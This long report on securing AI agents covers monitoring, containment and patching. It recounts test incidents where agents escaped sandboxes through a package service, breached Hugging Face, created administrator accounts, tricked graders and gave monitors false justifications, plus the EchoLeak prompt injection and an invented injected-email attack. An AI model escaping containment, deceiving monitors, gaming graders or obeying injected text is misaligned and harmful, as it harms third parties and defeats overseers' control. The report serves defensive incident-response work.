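A monitor that reads a model's reasoning cannot rely on finding explicit reasoning about harm, which appeared in only 11–57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that its target was not human. For example, it often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files.

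A monitor that accepts an agent's false justification for its behaviour will let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident at Anthropic in which the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour because false reasoning appeared to justify it. In an accounts department, an agent might similarly overwrite a supplier's account after deciding it is "only a test record". A monitor would do better to check that claim against the accounting system than to judge whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

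### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's test had more barriers than AISI's. Its agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access and could reach only an internal service that supplied software packages. But that service could reach the internet, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in it. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

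One agent gained control of the machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection at first, but the agent then went through the package service. The sandbox and the network limits were supposed to be separate layers, but both depended on that service, which the agents were allowed to use and were able to take over. OpenAI has since removed the service from this environment and added two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work.

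OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the package service and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
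- **5 July:** After the package service failed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber tests, with some fixes in place.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **19–20 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to stop the test and connect its agents to the breach, which Hugging Face had already made public.

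The monitoring on 27 June worked, and staff identified the right test, but incident responders did not realise at the time how significant the agents' communication was. Better detection alone would not have solved this, because someone also had to decide that strange behaviour in a test of hacking ability was a reason to end it.

The test also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives customers. OpenAI later ran its auto-review system on records of the incident, and the system flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it checked. In another experiment, the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they used the customer version of the surrounding software and its standing instructions. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

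OpenAI made these assessments itself, already knowing what had gone wrong, so they are weaker evidence than a test on a new incident would be. The claim about the monitor is still plausible, because these models wrote openly about their attempts to trick the test's automatic graders. Mythos 5's false justifications are a harder case, so a firm cannot assume that a monitor that catches one model's misconduct will catch another's.

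Both institutions had also given agents tasks that seemed impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. At AISI, an error in some prompts led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, although it also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. An accounts agent told to "clear all invoices by Friday" needs an acceptable way to report that it can't.

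### Stopping every copy

AISI could stop its agents within an hour because they belonged to one evaluation, but OpenAI needed much longer. It blocked the test on 20 July, but did not report until 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model, and on 29 July it shut down another version it had since identified. In the meantime, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

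Stopping an agent does not remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier intrusion and used it to regain administrator access. Before restarting its accounting agent after an incident, a firm should look for new accounts, copied keys and altered files, because the next agent may find them.

OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by task, type of agent or type of work. It now expects staff to pause an activity if its monitors raise a severe alert and staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the June scan would probably have stopped the test if the monitor had rated it as severe. OpenAI is also working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

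An automatic stop is easier to accept in a laboratory than in a business, because a false alarm that pauses an evaluation wastes computing time, but one that pauses the accounts agent on payday may delay wages. The accounts department could let the monitor immediately withdraw the agent's permission to propose payments while leaving it able to read invoices. A person would then decide whether to shut the agent down completely.

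### What the US agencies ask for

The document by NIST, the NSA and CISA appeared in October 2026, and Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, introduced it to a security audience. The agencies write of "super intelligence" agents, but their definition would fit many ordinary agents: a generative model, with software that gives it tools, acting by itself towards a goal. They list ten voluntary practices in five stages:

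| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly |

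Several of the agencies' detailed recommendations correspond to failures in the July incidents. The agencies want operators to state the limits of each task in the agent's instructions, restrict network access to an allowlist where possible, and route the remaining traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise operators to assume that agents will often find and exploit flaws and misconfigurations, to prepare ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, and to rehearse their response to incidents.

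An event can count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. The takeover of OpenAI's package service in June would qualify even without the July break-in at Hugging Face that followed. The agencies also want operators to set criteria for near-misses, which are events that could foreseeably have led to an incident. With clear criteria, on-call staff would not have to rely on their own judgement alone when deciding whether to stop a run.

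The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say it may also apply to organisations that deploy them. They give an unauthorised financial transaction as one example of a control incident, so a firm with an agent that handles its accounts could reasonably use the same list.

### Organisations harmed by someone else's agent

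Hugging Face was not training or evaluating the agents that attacked it, so a list written for the agents' operators is much less useful to a company in its position. In a TechRadar opinion article published on 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, Parnes (2026) objected that the guidance "leaves victims dangerously exposed".

The agencies' document offers a partial answer by telling operators to coordinate with affected parties and set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents and send information. AISI did something similar in August, when it notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, and contacted other affected parties. But the practices are voluntary, and an operator can warn a victim only after discovering that its own agent is responsible. OpenAI discovered its agent's role a week after the break-in ended. It had contacted Hugging Face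 three days earlier, but as a customer worried about its own data.

Meanwhile, Hugging Face had to defend itself without knowing whose agents they were. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, so it also changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

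To investigate, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. OpenAI's agents had not faced this obstacle because they had been running with such filters switched off. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It advises other organisations to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need one.

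OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams access to its models for defensive work, and invited other defenders to apply. This access helps with the filters, but a small manufacturer, for example, is unlikely to have applied before someone else's agent attacks it.

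## Where do software vulnerabilities and patching fit in?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. Vulnerability management is the layer that finds and fixes such flaws. A firm that runs agents has to apply it to the software built around them, such as frameworks, MCP servers and plug-ins. The firm also has to cover the ordinary programs it used long before it had agents, because AI now finds flaws in those programs faster than people can fix them.

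### Flaws in the agent's own software

A framework is ready-made code that runs an agent's loop of tool calls, and a plug-in adds an ability, such as reading scanned invoices. Both usually contain smaller components that other people wrote. Much of this code is open source, so anyone can read, use and adapt it, and the people who maintain it are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg leads one such project, curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. Stenberg (2026) describes modern digital infrastructure as "layers and layers of Open Source" in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*.

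A firm inherits the flaws in these components, which security teams call supply-chain flaws. The accounts agent's MCP server might be well written but rely on a faulty library for opening compressed files. The firm may never have heard of that library, so it needs a list of components to check whether a newly announced flaw affects it. Flaws in an MCP server deserve early attention, because the server may hold a key to the accounting system.

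Some components are deliberately harmful. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that an update to postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, copied users' messages to an outside address. Firms that updated promptly were the first to lose data. Firms can protect themselves by staying on a version they have checked and reviewing every change before updating, but this also delays security fixes.

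### Faster discovery in ordinary software

Scores on CyberGym, an academic test in which AI models look for vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model, according to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

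Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Maintainers now receive far more security reports. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, now gets roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that the project's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

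### From discovery to an installed patch

Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in the program that opens attachments for the accounts agent. Several people then have work to do before the firm is safe:

1. A researcher reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and checks whether a fix already exists.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the program's maintainers.
3. The maintainers decide whether it is a vulnerability, a harmless bug or a duplicate of an earlier report.
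4. They write a patch and release a new version, often with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue.
5. The firm tests the new version, perhaps by running last month's invoices through it and comparing the amounts.
6. The firm installs it on every machine that uses the program.

Anthropic's scans of open-source software show how many findings get stuck along the way. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, gives the totals from the company's public dashboard on 2 November:

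| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some of those reports were recent, so the share should rise. But most of what the model found has not reached maintainers, because people have reviewed only about a sixth of it.

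Stenberg estimates that assessing a vulnerability report takes hours to days, and longer for a good report than for a bad one, while writing the patch is usually quick.

### The exposure window

The exposure window runs from when an attacker could first attack a flaw to when the firm installs the patch. Its length depends on how quickly the maintainers and the firm work, and on when an attacker learns of the flaw.

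By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if the maintainers release one early. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Suppose the maintainers of the attachment program learn of the flaw on day 0 and release a patch on day 14. The details would become public around day 59. If the accounts department takes 30 days to test and install the patch (an assumption, since firms vary widely), it would be protected from day 44 onward.

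| How an attacker learns of the flaw | Window if the firm takes 30 days | Window if the firm takes 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Finds it independently on day 0 | 44 days | 21 days |
| Works it out from the patch on day 14 | 30 days | 7 days |
| Reads the published details on day 59 | None | None |

The 45-day delay is meant to put most attackers in the bottom row, but it works less well if they can use AI to study the patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so keeping the details secret protects users less than it used to. If so, the middle row is the realistic one, and the window depends entirely on how fast the firm installs the patch.

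Patches also do not always reach the version that firms use. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses "backport gaps", in which maintainers fix a flaw in a project's main code but not in a version already released. An attacker can study the fix while users of the released version have no patch to install.

The two-week average is probably optimistic as well. When Anthropic published the figure, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported, and an average of finished patches would leave out the slow ones. An attacker may also have found a flaw long before any researcher did, and could have had years to exploit an old one.

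### EchoLeak, an injection with a CVE number

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and company files. Researchers at Aim Security found that a hostile email could make Copilot send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft's injection filter did not detect the email, and its controls on outgoing content did not stop the data from leaving. In June 2025, Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, rated it critical and announced that it had already fixed the problem. It knew of no affected customers.

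Treating the injection as a software vulnerability had practical benefits. The researchers had an established way to report it privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, which protected every customer at once. Customers had nothing to test or install, but they also could not shorten their exposure, which lasted until Microsoft acted.

The fix for CVE-2025-32711 closed one way to get data out of Copilot but could not remove prompt injection itself, so an attacker might find another way with a different message. A patching team would be right to mark the CVE as resolved, but the firm should still limit the files that Copilot can read.

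### The Open Secure AI Alliance and its findings exchange

EchoLeak fitted the CVE system because Microsoft had something definite to change, but many agent failures don't fit it. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that when a model uses access it should not have reached, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". This is true of the model's behaviour, though a firm may still be able to patch the route the model took, as OpenAI could with its package service.

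The Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed a way to share information about such failures. NVIDIA launched the alliance on 27 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, to develop open tools that protect agents and other software. It began with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later, including Visa, BlackRock and Intel, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Members have also contributed code. Okta supplied agent identity software based on Cross App Access, Amazon supplied a language for writing access rules, and Microsoft supplied PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems.

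Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting of a proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for comment on 4 August. Organisations would report incidents and near-misses to SAFE in confidence. SAFE would notify anyone affected, look for control failures that recur across reports, and publish advice that other firms could test. It might also publish detection rules and machine-readable policies for firms to load into their systems.

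SAFE is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. Pilots who report to NASA can gain some protection from penalties, but a voluntary industry group cannot offer that on its own. SAFE would not change its members' legal duties, so a company's lawyers may see more risk than benefit in reporting. Krell expects reports of near-misses to be the most valuable, but near-misses are also the easiest incidents to leave unreported.

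Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance by 4 August, although it formed in the wake of OpenAI's incident and Anthropic disclosed its own incidents four days after the launch. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reports that NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation about a month later to give it a neutral home, and that the alliance was still "expected to" deliver SAFE at that point. There are no findings yet by which to judge SAFE.

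### Project QuiltWorks

Project QuiltWorks is for firms with more software flaws than they can fix. CrowdStrike (2026) launched it on 23 April with Accenture, EY, IBM's cybersecurity services, Kroll and OpenAI. The partners offer to assess a firm's security programme, scan its code with AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, rank the results, and help with repairs. CrowdStrike added eight partners in May, including KPMG and Infosys, and later brought in cyber insurers. In June, it announced that AWS had joined.

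The ranking is the most useful part for a firm with a long backlog. A standard severity score measures how bad a flaw could be in general. QuiltWorks' ranking also depends on whether attackers can reach the flaw in the firm's own systems and what they would gain. A moderate flaw in the accounts agent's MCP server might therefore rank above a severe one in a program with no network connection.

QuiltWorks is both a coalition and a commercial service, and CrowdStrike sells the related assessments as a 12-month subscription. Neither the launch announcement nor the June announcement includes figures for flaws found, flaws fixed or time saved.

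### Project Glasswing and its disputed results

Anthropic has published much more about Project Glasswing, which it started on 7 April to let defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners, which included Apple, AWS, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and NVIDIA. More than 40 other organisations got access, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Since October, members have been moving to a wider programme that gives vetted security teams access to models with fewer safeguards.

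*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites company figures showing that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. Outsiders cannot check either number because partners mostly scan their own private code. The total also counts vulnerabilities found rather than patched.

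Critics have examined Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects, which are easier to check. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, and just 15 new fixes in two months. Cornelißen points out that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard's 629 includes every flaw for which a patch appeared after Anthropic's report, even if the maintainers never replied. The 629 figure better reflects how many flaws are closed, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's report led to each patch.

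VulnCheck also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real. Anthropic (2026) bases this rate only on findings that outside firms have reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. At that rate, the model seldom invents a problem, but a real bug may still not be worth an urgent patch.

Claude tends to overrate the severity of vulnerabilities. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) calculated that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A firm that prioritised patches by Claude's ratings would put nearly all of them at the top of its list.

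By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of those flaws. The count alone doesn't show whether the flaws are of little use to attackers or people patched them in time. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so both have an interest in how people read these numbers.

Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. Its reason is that details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. As a partial answer, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding and releases the full text later, so that anyone can confirm the text has not changed. The fingerprint shows when Anthropic recorded a finding, but not whether the finding is correct.

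### Automated patching

If AI finds flaws faster than people can patch them, an obvious response is to have AI write patches too. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many Glasswing partners already do this and use the model to check new code before release. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Stenberg is frank about the burden of AI reports, but he also credits the tools with generating patches, test cases and programs that reproduce a flaw.

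In the earlier example, writing the patch in one day instead of fourteen would shorten the 44-day window to 31 days. It would not shorten the 30-day window, because that window opens when the patch appears. To gain from faster patches, the accounts department would also have to test and install them faster.

Testing is harder to speed up, because AI-written patches can fail. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews a co-author of a study of how often such patches succeed. If the failure rate is close to the half in the title, a firm that installed the patches without checking them would often wrongly believe it was protected. The Hacker News adds that an AI-written patch can introduce a new vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Claude Security requires a person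 to review and approve every patch. That is sensible, but patches can then go out only as fast as people can review them.

Businesses can at least assign paid staff to this work. Anthropic says Claude Security's customers were fast partly because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source patches usually depend on volunteers. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a similar warning that coding tools create more review work for maintainers while many projects lack reliable funding. Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

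The cost of finding flaws has fallen much further than the cost of assessing them. Stenberg quotes an estimate by the company Contrast Security for an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer review the findings at half an hour each would cost $128,000, excluding fixes.

Most of Anthropic's support for open source does little to pay for that time, because it comes as credits for using Anthropic's models. Anthropic has committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing participants and another $35 million to organisations that help secure open-source software. These credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but not for a volunteer's time reviewing it. Anthropic has also donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations.

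Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a faster, opt-in service that sends maintainers the model's reports without human review. It is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. For other projects, it could move the checking from Anthropic's contractors to unpaid maintainers. According to VulnCheck, curl had published 34 of the scanner's reports by November. It had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess the other nine. Since late October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be public, which saves its maintainers work but reveals the flaws before a patch exists.

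Other projects do more of the checking before they contact a maintainer. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Cornelißen's own small scanning project checked and reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% of the flaws now reportedly have a fix. Small numbers make this easier, but the result suggests that maintainers act on reports they can trust.

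Coordination could remove some of the duplicates that Torvalds complained about. The Linux Foundation's Akrites project coordinates repairs and disclosure for critical open-source software. Its backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a planned clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Poireault (2026) reported in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* that Red Hat, which supplies open-source software to businesses, takes on repairs itself through Project Lightwell and had dealt with 400 vulnerabilities by October.

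A firm still has to decide which patches to install without a person's approval. Hurried updates can cause failures, a concern that a run of outages in November 2026 made more pressing. An agent that installs patches also needs powerful access. The accounts department could install updates to the attachment program automatically once a test on old invoices gives the same amounts as before. For the payment system, where a faulty update could stop wages or send money to the wrong account, someone should approve each patch. Until then, the firm can switch off the vulnerable feature or block the agent from using it.

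## How are the layers meant to work together?

The blueprints rely on one product detecting a danger and another, often from a different vendor, acting on it. If the accounts agent proposes a payment to an unfamiliar account, the gateway in front of the payment tool may be the first to detect it. But the gateway can only block requests that pass through it. The identity provider can cut off the agent's access more widely if it receives a warning.

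Eric Kelleher, Okta's president, gives an example in *Okta builds shared architecture for agent runtime security* (Anthony, 2026). Okta compares the systems an agent is connecting to with those it has permission to use, and a mismatch is a reason for suspicion. Okta holds the permissions, but much of the evidence about connections comes from security software on computers and networks, often supplied by other companies.

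Login systems used to have no channel for such warnings. An identity provider verified a user at login, and applications then relied on that check until the session ended, often days or weeks later. According to the OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body for digital identity, firms had to choose between constantly asking people to log in and relying on outdated information.

### Three standards for sharing warnings

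The Blueprint Alliance's design draws on three open standards:

- The **Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)** is a common format for recording security events.
- The **Shared Signals Framework (SSF)** delivers risk signals from one product to another.
- The **Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP)** defines particular messages, such as one reporting that a session has been revoked.

Without a common log format, an email filter and a gateway might record the same agent under different field names, and someone would have to write a converter to search both logs together. VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* describes how OCSF, which provides a common format, saves this work and leaves more time for connecting related events. Connecting them matters most when each event is weak evidence on its own. A supplier's email and a request to pay a new account are both ordinary, but an agent that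 makes the request seconds after reading the email deserves a closer look.

According to AWS, a member of the alliance, OCSF now covers AI workloads and has had more than 1,280 contributors from 200 organisations. In December 2025, members of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, supported ratifying it as an international standard.

SSF connects a product that sends warnings (the transmitter) to one that receives them. As Tulshibagwale explained in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* (2025), the two products first agree on which types of event to share. The transmitter then sends each event as a "security event token", a message that, unlike an access token, doesn't grant access to anything. It can push messages as events happen, or the receiver can ask for new ones at intervals (polling). Signatures let the receiver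 check where a message came from. Without them, an attacker could shut down a firm's agents by sending false warnings.

Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define eight types of message. Five of them could be useful for the accounts agent:

| CAEP message | What it reports | Possible use for the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level change | A new level of low, medium or high | The agent's risk rises to high after a strange payment request |
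| Session revoked | A session has ended early | The accounting system stops accepting the agent's requests |
| Token claims change | A detail in a token has a new value | The agent can still read invoices but can no longer propose payments |
| Credential change | A credential is new, altered, revoked or deleted | The firm has replaced the agent's certificate |
| Device compliance change | A device has started or stopped meeting the firm's rules | The computer running the agent is missing a required update |

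These messages report changes, and the receiver decides how to respond. A high risk level does not require an identity provider to revoke anything, so the firm has to write a rule for when to do so.

CAEP covers "human or robotic users", which could include AI agents, but its vocabulary predates most of them. A risk message must specify what kind of thing is at risk, and the listed kinds include users, devices and sessions but not agents. The reason for the change in risk is free text, so two vendors could both follow the standard and still describe the same danger in different words.

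The OpenID Foundation approved SSF and CAEP as final specifications in September 2025, along with a third specification for reporting changes in account security. API Evangelist reports that the vote was 85 to 1, with 25 abstentions, and considers the three specifications more mature than most standards for agent identity.

### One attack on the accounts agent

The following hypothetical sequence, with invented times, shows how the published design is supposed to work.

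At 10:00, a clerk asks the accounts agent to deal with Harlow Paper's latest email. The identity provider issues the agent a 60-minute access token. Nobody at the firm knows that an attacker has taken over Harlow Paper's mailbox.

1. **10:10:** The agent fetches the email, which contains hostile text. The injection filter scans the email but does not detect the text.
2. **10:11:** The model obeys the text and proposes a payment to a new bank account.
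3. **10:12:** The gateway holds the proposal because the account is not on file for Harlow Paper. It records the request in OCSF format, with the names of the agent and the clerk.
4. **Seconds later:** Monitoring software matches this record with the email that the agent has just read. It raises the agent's risk level from low to high and sends a risk signal to the identity provider.
5. The identity provider checks the signature on the signal. Under the firm's rule for agents that handle payments, a high risk level means revoking access, so the identity provider cancels the agent's token and sends a "session revoked" message to the accounting system and the mail server.
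6. The agent makes its next tool call, a request for the firm's list of suppliers. Its token would normally work for almost 48 more minutes, but the accounting system has received the message and refuses the request.
7. The security team receives an alert, and the clerk phones Harlow Paper on a number already on file.

In simplified form, the risk signal in step 4 might look like this:

```
event:           risk-level-change
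subject:         accounts-agent
principal:       USER
previous_level:  LOW
current_level:   HIGH
risk_reason:     PAYMENT_TO_UNKNOWN_ACCOUNT
```

The gateway's rule stopped the payment before any signal went out. The signal is still useful because it stops whatever the misled agent tries next, including requests that do not pass through that gateway.

The gateway, monitoring software, identity provider and accounting system could come from four vendors, and all four have to identify the same agent. If the gateway lists it as "accounts-agent" and the identity provider lists it only by a number, someone has to link the two identifiers beforehand. Otherwise, the identity provider could receive a valid warning and have no way to tell which agent's token to cancel.

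Kelleher expects that some agents will cross a boundary while exploring a legitimate task, and that firms will want to redirect them rather than revoke all their access. In this example, the identity provider could send a "token claims change" message to report that the agent may no longer propose payments. The agent could still read invoices, but it could also keep following the attacker's instructions to look for information, so the firm would be safer removing all of the agent's access until someone has read the email.

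### Why token lifetime matters

Many systems check only an access token's signature, permissions and expiry time. This is fast because they do not have to contact the identity provider for each request. But they will keep accepting a token after the provider has cancelled it, unless they receive a message about the cancellation.

If a token lasts *L* minutes and a product detects the danger *t* minutes after the token was issued, a system that checks only the expiry time will accept the token for another *L* − *t* minutes. In the example, that is 60 − 12 = 48 minutes. If the danger is equally likely to be detected at any point in the hour, the average is 30 minutes.

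An agent can do a lot in that time. Suppose it makes one tool call every ten seconds, and a pushed message takes five seconds to arrive:

| How the accounting system checks the token | Longest the token works after 10:12 | Tool calls in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, expiry time only | 48 minutes | 288 |
| 60-minute token, polls for signals every five minutes | About 5 minutes | About 30 |
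| 60-minute token, receives pushed signals | 5 seconds | At most 1 |
| 5-minute token, expiry time only | 5 minutes | 30 |

*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026) defines tokens that last up to 60 minutes as "short-lived", so an hour is not an unusually long lifetime. However, that definition covers the tokens that products use to set up signal streams, not those that agents use. For agents, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends much shorter lifetimes of seconds or minutes.

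A firm with five-minute tokens still needs signals, although the last row of the table may suggest otherwise. The identity provider will keep renewing a misled agent's token unless it is warned of the danger. With short lifetimes, the warning only has to reach the identity provider, not every system the agent uses. In exchange, the identity provider has to issue twelve tokens an hour instead of one.

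A signal can also fail to arrive, and the accounting system will then keep accepting the token. SSF lets a receiver request a test message to check its connection, but a short token lifetime is still a sensible backup.

### From the investigation to the patching queue

After containing the agent, the firm has to find out why the filter missed the hostile text. The filter may have scanned the text and wrongly classified it as safe. No patch can rule out such errors, but the firm can send the example to the filter's vendor and limit what the agent may do after reading outside email.

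Suppose the investigator instead finds that a bug in the program that extracts text from attachments kept part of a document from reaching the filter. This is an ordinary vulnerability, so it enters the patching queue, where it should rank high because it lies on a path from outside email to a payment tool. The firm's list of components shows which other agents use the program. Until the patch is ready, the firm can stop the agent from opening attachments. It should repeat the test that exposed the bug before lifting that restriction.

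The signalling standards help little with this step. None of CAEP's eight messages is designed to report a software flaw. A "device compliance change" message could report that a computer no longer meets the firm's rules because it lacks a patch, and the identity provider could then keep agents on that computer away from payments. But someone must first discover the flaw and enter it in the patching team's system. The alliance's design therefore depends on cooperation between two teams that may rarely talk to each other.

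If the filter simply misjudged the text, there is no flaw to put in the queue, but the firm could still report the case to the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange so that others can learn from it.

### Okta's runtime gateway

Okta has traditionally decided who gets access and then left the path between users and applications, but its Agent Gateway stays in that path. Ric Smith, who runs Okta's products and technology, told Anthony that this was "a very different transition" for the company and would let it make many more authorisation decisions.

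As described by Okta (2026), the agent connects to the gateway instead of connecting to each tool directly. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway:

1. checks the identity of the agent and the user behind it;
2. checks the policies that apply to the agent;
3. obtains a short-lived credential for the tool, while keeping the underlying credentials away from the agent;
4. logs the agent, the user and the outcome.

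The gateway works with any agent that can connect to an outside MCP server, without changes to the agent's code. This matters because firms buy 76% of their AI applications, according to Okta, and often cannot easily modify them.

For the accounts agent, the gateway could combine several steps in the sequence. Okta would already have identified the agent and could block its next request without waiting for a message to reach the accounting system. This leaves fewer connections that can fail, but it makes the firm more dependent on Okta and only works for requests that go through the gateway.

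Okta's announcement lists preventing prompt injections among the gateway's benefits, but the feature it describes only prevents a misled agent from stealing credentials. Hostile text could still mislead the agent into making a harmful request that its permissions allow.

Smith wants Okta to judge such requests by examining both the prompts that enter a model and the actions it proposes. The gateway already covers the actions. Okta plans to add "intent-based authorization" in 2027. This would use an agent's context and permitted tools to decide whether to grant access. Smith acknowledges that it is hard to set permissions narrowly enough without blocking legitimate work. Okta has also bought Permiso Security, whose software looks for suspicious behaviour across several identity providers and cloud services (Okta, 2026).

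### What vendors have demonstrated, released and planned

The best public evidence that different companies' products can exchange these signals using the final SSF and CAEP standards comes from tests at a conference in California in October 2025. OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports on eight implementations, from Google, IBM, Jamf, Okta, Omnissa, SailPoint and the identity company SGNL, which entered two. Okta's product passed as both a transmitter and a receiver of pushed messages. The tests did not cover AI agents, and most of the companies that later formed the Blueprint Alliance did not take part.

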